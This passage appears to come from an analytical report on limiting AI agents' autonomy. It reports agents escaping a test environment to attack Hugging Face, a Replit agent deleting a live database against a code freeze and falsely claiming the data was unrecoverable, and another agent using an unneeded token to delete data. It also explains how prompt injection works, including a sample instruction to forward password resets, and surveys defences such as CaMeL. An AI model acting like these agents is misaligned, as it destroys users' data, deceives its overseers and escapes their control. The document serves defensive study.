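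The main drawback of complete separation would have been the money and time it required. A sandbox only carries out commands from a model running on other computers, so those computers would have to be enclosed too, which would tie up expensive hardware. Separation also wouldn't have stopped the agents from cheating or from attacking other machines inside the enclosure. But they couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, however clever they were.

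OpenAI went a long way towards isolating the agents once it had to. On 20 July it began blocking all outgoing connections from the research environment where they ran, and it later removed the package store from that environment. Its first announcement said the strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". That slowdown was presumably why OpenAI hadn't imposed them earlier, and it looks small compared with what happened without them.

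### What OpenAI changed

Part of OpenAI's response was to withhold autonomy in the strict sense. It blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the experimental model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Other work had to wait for stronger sandboxes and for networks designed so that one compromised service no longer opens a way out.

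The rest of the response relies heavily on monitoring. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning and actions whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI makes the claim after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve the monitoring.

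Detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because on 27 June staff had an alert and let the test continue. A change in the rules may matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue a test, from whoever wants to stop it, where it had been at least in practice. The rule is still an administrative control, and people can talk themselves into calling an alert false. Monitoring may also become less effective, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that overseeing frontier models is getting more difficult.

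### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

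These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the impression they give. Its technical report attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. Safety planning rarely requires enough foresight to list unknown software flaws in advance, which nobody at OpenAI could have done. After 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had taken over the package store, and it resumed testing with a repaired version of the store. Another escape was then foreseeable, even if an attack on Hugging Face in particular was not. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

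Pointing to the same problem at other companies doesn't help OpenAI much either. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. These incidents support OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but they also make the July escape harder to describe as a surprise.

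### Better-behaved models

Some evidence suggests that newer models cross such boundaries less often. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This improvement is in the model's inclination to break out, which stronger isolation would not change. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

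A low rate of misbehavior is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in July, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic designed its scenarios to make crossing the boundary easy, while most of OpenAI's agents never found the message board. Still, the July attack shows how much harm a few per cent of agents can do when they can find one another. A programmer who runs one agent on a backed-up project folder can reasonably supervise it less if the rate is 3%, but a company that runs thousands of agents with their safeguards off, on tasks that reward breaking in, should still disconnect the machines.

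## Agents that read untrusted content

Disconnecting the machines doesn't work for an email assistant, because its job is to read strangers' messages and answer some of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, whereas an email assistant can do harm by obeying an outsider. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines a message telling the assistant that its owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. An assistant that complied would give the sender a way into the owner's other accounts and remove the evidence.

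Willison named this attack "prompt injection" in 2022. The attacker needs only the owner's email address, not a password or access to the owner's computer.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the text of an email as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Nothing forces it to treat one part as instructions and another as material to read. Developers can't simply train it to ignore instructions, because its usefulness depends on following instructions written in plain language.

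*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. On a badly built website, a visitor could type an SQL command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and other text, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix.

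As partial defences, developers can train a model to prioritise its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter incoming content. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such measures help but are not yet reliable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

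Emails cost almost nothing to send, and at a success rate of 0.5%, 200 of them would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success if attempts were independent. However, most spammers are less skilled than people who enter hacking competitions.

### Three powers that are dangerous together

Willison advises looking at what a hijacked assistant could do instead of relying on the model to refuse malicious instructions. His "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An email assistant has all three from the start. The last is the easiest to overlook, because an agent that can load an image from a web address, or show its user a link to click, can pass stolen data to whoever controls that address.

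Willison lists more than a dozen products where people had found leaks of this type, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data left rather than by making the model better at resisting attacks. This is elimination on a small scale, but it doesn't protect users who connect tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination.

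Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three powers within a session, which begins with an empty memory. Meta defines the powers more broadly than Willison does, adding access to sensitive systems to private data, and changing anything to communicating. The broader version is better for most purposes, because an attacker may want to delete a file or make a payment rather than steal information.

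Meta says an agent that needs all three powers shouldn't run autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. This exception for supervised agents is lenient, given how developers treated approval prompts in Claude Code. Meta mentions a user blindly confirming a warning as one way the rule can fail.

Approval should work better for email than for shell commands, since anyone can read a draft. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider the burden of approval fairly low on a desktop computer but significantly higher when the user talks to the assistant through a phone or watch. They also warn that even a vigilant user could miss information that an attack had hidden in an outgoing message.

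### What the assistant loses under each removal

If the developer removes the untrusted content, the assistant reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can search the owner's files and send replies without asking, but it ignores everyone else, including new customers, job applicants and delivery companies, so it would be of little use to a sales department. The protection also depends on friends keeping control of their accounts and not forwarding an attacker's text. This approach suits agents whose sources a firm controls. Meta suggests it for an internal coding agent, which would read only material whose authorship the firm can trace.

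Removing private data limits an email assistant even more. In Meta's example, the assistant runs in a test environment with no real emails, so it is useful for little besides training. A web research agent loses far less. Meta proposes running that agent's browser in a sandbox where the user isn't logged in to anything. The agent can still compare hotels, and a malicious hotel page can't make it read the user's bank statements. However, the agent also can't book a room with the user's saved card.

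The third option is to restrict what the assistant can change or send. It can read the whole inbox, summarise it and draft replies, but it sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The owner loses automatic replies to strangers and must spend some time checking drafts. For most people this is the best of the three options, because finding and summarising information is a large part of what an email assistant is for.

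Whether the restriction works depends on its details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a list of trusted recipients would keep secrets from leaving a company but wouldn't stop a hijacked assistant from asking a colleague to approve something dangerous. The assistant also shouldn't be able to delete messages or hide them in obscure folders, because an attacker might want the owner to miss a warning. Even a read-only assistant can mislead its owner with a false summary. Meta's Rule of Two doesn't cover this kind of misinformation or ordinary mistakes, so an agent can satisfy the rule and still delete the wrong records from a customer database.

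Developers can also change the agent's powers partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to anything private. When it then gains access to internal systems, it permanently loses the ability to communicate, because by then it may have read an attacker's instructions.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for designs that keep more of the assistant's usefulness than removing a whole power would. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each of the six designs they describe gives up the ability to do arbitrary tasks. In the hierarchy of controls, these designs are substitutions.

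In the simplest design, the model only translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. This prevents prompt injection through those results, but the agent can't do any task that requires reading them. Another design processes each document separately. To find this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to an isolated model that can answer only yes or no. An attacker could still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but they could do that anyway by sending a fake one.

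CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is more ambitious. It builds on a proposal Willison made in 2023 to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address and sends a reminder to that address.
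2. An interpreter, which is conventional software and not an AI model, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email's contents.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its rules. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

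The fixed plan and the labels stop different attacks. An emailed instruction to forward every password reset has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the email can't add one. But an email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the labels stop the program from sending the message there.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and shows when each of the two protections is needed. In 97 combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan was generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained every action the attacker needed. For instance, if the agent is already going to make a payment, the attacker only has to change which account receives it.

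CaMeL therefore comes close to eliminating unplanned actions, and unlike a classifier it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But Garby and colleagues found that its tracking could miss a secret that someone could infer from a step the program had skipped. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger gap when they connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL's fixed plans. One agent retrieved information about job applicants from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the result into its request to a third agent, which treated the planted instruction as part of that request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

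Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. The failure resembles the leaked access token in Sotiropoulos's example, where the list of permissions looked safe but didn't show a route through another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved the problem by making agents pass instructions and data to one another separately, which is roughly how engineers fixed SQL injection.

### The cost in completed tasks

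Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Measurements have been less encouraging. Many come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Attackers' instructions are planted in the material the agent reads. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each present a rival defence and compare it with CaMeL. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share.

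| Test | Tasks completed in the comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, tasks including banking and office work | 82.7% with no defence | Under 50% |
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | About twice as many with CaMeL's data rules off | 37.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, AssetOpsBench | No defence | 21.6 percentage points fewer, with data rules off |

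In return, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these benchmarks. In the *SecureClaw* test, none of 629 attacks succeeded against it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. Their own extension reduced this to zero.

CaMeL's effect on task completion is less certain than the table suggests. Three of the four teams were promoting an alternative to CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison, which may have made CaMeL perform worse. The fourth team had an interest in CaMeL doing well, since one of its members, Ilia Shumailov, helped design it. That team also ran CaMeL without the rules on where data may flow. Those rules seem to cause most of the loss, because switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL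 completed in tests by Garby and colleagues.

Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by 13.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 21.6 across all five models. This makes sense because the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the untrusted material, and stronger models write better programs. But stronger models also resist more attacks on their own. No attack in the multi-agent AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on that benchmark adding CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks completed without measurably improving safety.

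Newer designs may offer a better trade-off between security and usefulness. *Kairos* reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% while completing 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the undefended agent. On more open-ended tasks under attack, though, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its data rules on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

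Those two failures are more informative about withholding autonomy than the averages are. In both, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked. A rule strict enough to stop the attack would also stop the legitimate payment, because in both cases the agent takes the recipient from an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues note that several independently built systems have trouble with the same few cases.

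This problem arises whenever an owner tells an email assistant to "pay the bills that come in". A firm can restrict payments to suppliers it has already approved, or have someone check each new payee against a source other than the email. If it can do neither, it should withhold the task from the agent, because a better design won't enable the agent to determine which strangers are owed money.

Agents that operate a web browser by looking at the screen are harder to protect by planning ahead, since the plan has to allow for pages the agent hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to these agents, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A page can still influence which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows, and one attack that altered what the agent saw on the screen got past even the strongest additional checks, which raised total token use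 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent. If a browser agent only does research, running it without the user's logins is simpler and probably safer.

### The UK centre's advice

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can persuade to misuse its powers. Developers should assume that an attacker who gets a message to the model can use any of its tools, and should work out the worst possible result. He also endorses a rule of thumb, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

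Applied strictly, the rule severely limits what an assistant can do. A stranger who emails someone can't search that person's inbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to search it either. The assistant then couldn't answer a simple question about last month's order without help from a person or a design like CaMeL.

David C wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also wants them to log the model's activity, because repeated failed tool calls may reveal an attacker practising. If a system can't tolerate the remaining security risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The post doesn't give examples, but an assistant that resets customers' passwords when asked to by email would be an obvious candidate, unlike one that sorts newsletters.

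David C also favors deciding early because he fears that companies are repeating with AI what they did with SQL databases. Businesses built these databases into their websites before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and a decade of break-ins followed before better defaults made the flaw rare.

### None of 720 attempts

The best evidence against this caution comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode, the automatic check on Claude Code's actions. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, ten times each. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An Anthropic employee suggested the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". By October, Anthropic was preparing to make auto mode the default in most of its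 Claude apps, not just Claude Code.

This improvement weakens any claim that any attacker who tries will soon compromise an agent with all three powers. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic also rules out the simplest way to inflate the score. If all 720 attempts were independent, the result would make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But ten runs of one scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together, and counting each scenario as one observation, for 72 in total, raises that limit to about 4%.

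Statistics of this kind also apply to future attacks only if those attacks resemble the ones in the test. Attackers choose their attacks and keep the ones that work. Rehberger published his successful attack on auto mode less than three weeks after the announcement. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but these results show that the rate for a well-chosen attack isn't close to zero.

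The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how Claude handled a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger searched for one it would miss. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn against interpreting GPT-5.5's perfect score in their own test as general robustness. In another test, the safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses found earlier.

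Contests in which people can adapt their attacks are more informative than a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Reflection is sponsoring it with other leading AI developers. If hundreds of well-paid attackers failed against an agent, that would be much stronger evidence that the agent is secure than another perfect score on a fixed set.

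For now, the 720 attempts justify giving agents more freedom where a rare successful attempt would do limited damage. For example, a hobby club's email assistant could perhaps answer strangers without asking for approval, since its inbox contains little more than match times and subscription reminders.

A law firm handling a confidential merger should still keep its assistant from sending anything to outsiders until a person has read it. The evaluation tested coding agents, not email assistants, and an attacker with a motive would keep trying. Many firms may also use the same assistant and model, so an attack that works on one could work on all of them at once. A low average success rate gives little protection against that, but if the assistant can't send the documents on its own, they stay inside the firm even if it follows the attacker's instructions.

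## Agents with access to production systems

An agent can also do serious harm when nobody is attacking it, even against its user's instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

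### The code freeze

Lemkin had been working with the agent for about nine days. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions required the agent to get explicit permission before changing anything and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the live system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

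During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran a command, without asking, that deleted records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It later wrote that it had "panicked". A language model will produce an explanation like this whenever a user asks for one, so the explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every earlier version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it restored the data. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described the feature. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim. heise reports that he still lost around 100 hours of work. The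 damage could have been much worse if the app, which held real data, had been more than a demo.

The freeze was an administrative control because it existed only as text for the model to read. The agent could still write to the live database, so the data was safe only if the agent complied every time. Repeating the warning eleven times didn't remove that access. On 20 July, after the restoration, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

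Lemkin had few stronger controls available. SaaStr says that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce, and that its team never imagined the test version and the live app shared one database. He could have kept real records out of the app until he finished building it, but he would have needed to know about the shared database to see why that mattered.

### Separating test data from live data

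Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically give each app separate databases for development and production. He also promised better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can currently create and alter tables in the development database, but can only read the production database, through a read-only copy. The agent can no longer change live data directly, which is elimination, the top level of the hierarchy. The development database is also a substitute in the chemical engineers' sense, because it gives the agent something less hazardous to experiment on.

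The agent can still affect production data indirectly. When the owner publishes a new version of the app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the development database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy and waits for approval. This is an engineering control followed by an administrative one, and the owner can still make a mistake. For example, if the agent has renamed a column and the owner doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in that column is lost. The agent also writes the published app's code, which can change live data, so a bug could delete customers' records. An owner who connects the app to an outside database has to set up the separation between development and production there.

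These gaps are much smaller than the original one, and closing the original made the agent only slightly less useful. The agent can still investigate a problem with live data, and the owner makes the correction by hand. An owner who corrects records every day will find this tedious, but most of what people want from a coding agent happens in development.

Existing apps took longer to change. On 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss, Replit shut down old databases that several apps shared. It offers instructions to owners whose published apps then stopped working.

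### An expert's approval

Having an expert involved does not always prevent these accidents. Lemkin was building software without a developer, but Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform, the tool that destroyed his own database. He also founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. Terraform creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. It keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages, and its destroy command deletes everything on the list.

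In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code to set up a second website on 26 February 2026. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that ran his course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev had also just changed laptops and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without that record of what existed, Terraform began creating everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so the work started before he had taken in the plan. He stopped it and asked Claude to show him a list of the duplicates before deleting them, and to leave production alone.

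While Claude was deleting duplicate resources, Grigorev copied the old state file across. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, which added the live course platform to the list of resources Terraform managed. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed running the destroy command because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

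The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database holding two and a half years of homework and projects, including one table with 1.9 million rows. The automatic backups were also lost, because Amazon's cloud service deletes them along with the database. Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traces Grigorev's loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. People often make such mistakes when they change laptops, but this one was so destructive because the agent could delete the live database. Lemkin's agent disobeyed an instruction, whereas Grigorev's gave him good advice about separation and later proposed the destructive command. A more obedient model would have helped Lemkin, but perhaps not Grigorev, who approved the command while mistaken about what it would delete.

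Grigorev added more review, but the larger change was reducing the agent's access. Claude Code may no longer run Terraform commands or write files in that work. He reads each plan and carries out every destructive action himself. He also switched on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. A nightly test checks that a backup can be restored. In the hierarchy's terms, he substituted an adviser for an agent and added engineering controls and better recovery.

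He admits the substitution is incomplete. He told Rootly that an agent shouldn't be able to reach a production database at all, because a capable one can find a way around a blocked command. He had read about a coding agent that was blocked from deleting files with the usual command, so it wrote a short program to delete them. Yet he keeps test and live systems in one cloud account, since running two would be too much overhead for one person. That seems reasonable for student homework with tested backups, but a hospital or a bank should pay for the second account.

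### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation for business software, decided which powers to withhold from its agent before it went live, whereas the agents Lemkin and Grigorev used lost powers after an accident. Dayos replaced its internal IT help desk software with an agent that reads every request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, includes Dayos as a case study.

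Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. Dayos used these scores to sort the types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Proposes a solution to the employee who asked, adjusts it until they are satisfied, and closes the request |
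| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

The agent acts on Tier 1 requests without an engineer seeing them first. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. Tier 2 relies on an administrative control, and Tier 3 relies on elimination. If Lemkin's app had been under this scheme, changes to its live database would probably have been in Tier 3.

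The switch took 45 days and saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees for the old software. This figure excludes staff time and the cost of running the agent. The saving doesn't depend on full autonomy, since Dayos could cancel the licence and still leave a tenth of the requests to people. The company says it will reconsider automating specific Tier 3 actions once safeguards improve and have been shown to work in real environments. Its examples of such safeguards are agents that check one another's work and systems that detect unusual activity as it happens.

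The case study is good evidence that a firm can withhold a tenth of its requests from an agent and still automate most of the rest, but weak evidence that the result is safe, because Dayos built the agent on a platform it sells and the study gives no error rates for any tier.

### How a risky request could end up in Tier 1

Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, but giving someone access usually means changing their permissions. An employee could file an "access request" for either the shared holiday calendar or the payroll system. If the agent goes by the label, it may treat the payroll request as routine.

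The effect of a misclassified request depends on the agent's permissions. If its account can add people to the calendar but not to payroll, the request fails and someone has to look at it. If its account can do both, Tier 3 is only a rule that the agent must apply correctly to each request, much like Lemkin's code freeze. The case study doesn't specify which of these setups Dayos chose. A firm copying the scheme should write the withheld powers into the agent's credentials, naming each system and action, and treat request classification as a convenience.

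Password resets carry a different risk, because someone who has forgotten a password may be unable to log in to prove who they are. An impostor could request a reset and then confirm that the agent's solution is satisfactory. The firm can reset the password again, but it can't undo whatever the impostor read or sent in the meantime. The damage depends on whose password it is. Resets for ordinary staff could stay in Tier 1 if a separate system verifies identity. Resets for administrators belong in Tier 3, since an administrator's account may be able to do everything that Dayos withheld from the agent.

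Even with correct classification, an agent may do something unrelated to the request. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Railway, which hosted the data, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something else, found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that his company had created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could delete production data.

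Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data. Sorting the original task by severity wouldn't have protected the database, because a help desk would probably have put the task in a low tier. The agent could delete the database because it had access to a token that the task didn't require.

### The cost of the withheld tenth

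The 10% of requests withheld from the agent may account for considerably more than 10% of the work. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 requests a month, and that without an agent its staff would need 5 minutes for each Tier 1 request, 30 minutes for each Tier 2 request and 45 minutes for each Tier 3 request. The withheld requests would then take 75 hours a month, or 27% of the total time.

The firm wouldn't save all 75 hours by moving these requests to Tier 2, because an engineer would still have to check the agent's proposals. If a careful check took 15 minutes, the firm would save 50 hours a month. At $75 an hour, withholding the tenth therefore costs $45,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but the right comparison is probably between that cost and the cost of the accidents prevented. In this example, withholding pays for itself if it prevents one extra $45,000 accident a year, or one extra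 $450,000 accident every ten years.

The word "extra" matters because engineers also break production systems. Grigorev, for example, left the state file on the wrong laptop himself. A firm should compare the agent's record with that of its engineers on the same kind of change. It can collect this evidence by letting the agent draft deployments that people carry out, which would also recover some of the 50 hours. Dayos's rule that the agent doesn't touch Tier 3 may be stricter than necessary, unless the company worries that engineers would run the drafts without reading them.

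That worry already applies to Tier 2, which makes up 30% of requests and is vulnerable to the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's prompts. Dayos has some advantages, since its approvers are qualified engineers and the agent gives them a written diagnosis with each proposed fix. IMDA suggests checking that reviewers are still reading by monitoring how often they overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. An engineer who approves 60 fixes in a row, each within ten seconds, isn't providing the protection that Tier 2 assumes.

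Dayos also gives no threshold for when a safeguard has been shown to work well enough to reopen Tier 3, and both of its examples work only some of the time. Agents that check one another may miss the same errors, and an alarm may come after the damage. Making an action easy to undo would be a stronger reason to move it out of Tier 3. If a firm can restore the previous version of its software in a minute, a bad deployment is easy to reverse as long as it leaves the data intact, and an agent could perhaps make such deployments with an engineer's approval.

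### Small errors that add up

Dayos accepts mistakes in Tier 1 because it can correct them, but a firm has to find a mistake first, often before a deadline. After the PocketOS accident, for example, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). An audit every two weeks would catch in time only the deletions made in the last two days of the cycle, about one in seven, and only if the reviewer's sample included them. Dayos doesn't put deletions in Tier 1, but a firm that borrows its scheme should count an action as reversible only if it will notice a mistake in time to undo it.

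Sampling is good at finding mistakes that an agent makes often. If a reviewer reads one request in ten and the agent has made the same mistake fifty times, the chance that the sample includes at least one instance is over 99%. For a mistake that occurs once, the chance is 10%. Tier 1 should therefore contain only tasks where the firm can tolerate a rare error that nobody finds.

Access requests may fail this test because the errors accumulate. Suppose the agent handles 200 requests a month and wrongly grants two. After a year, 24 people have access they shouldn't have, and an audit of one in ten grants will have found two or three of them. Most of these errors may be harmless, but one employee might now be able both to add a supplier and to approve payments to it, a combination firms normally forbid because it makes fraud easy. Each grant looked minor and reversible when the agent made it,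 so scoring requests one at a time would miss the problem.

Errors can also compound when one step relies on another. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Grigorev's mistakes compounded in a similar way that evening. Reusing the old project, moving the state file and clearing away duplicates each seemed sensible when he did it.

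Accumulated access is fairly easy to limit. The firm can make each grant expire after 90 days unless someone renews it, have its software reject forbidden combinations of access, and review the full list of who has access to which systems instead of a sample of the agent's decisions. Most access requests can then stay in Tier 1. If the firm doesn't take these measures, the agent should handle requests only for a short list of harmless systems and leave the rest to an engineer.

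## Proposals to replace autonomous agents with less autonomous AI

Two proposals from February 2025 would withhold autonomy across the whole field. Four researchers at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a different kind of AI, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In the hierarchy of controls, the first proposal is elimination and the second is substitution.

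### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model decides, whereas Feng and colleagues' five levels go by the role left to the user. Applied to the customer database, the ranking looks like this:

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
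| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises a customer's record |
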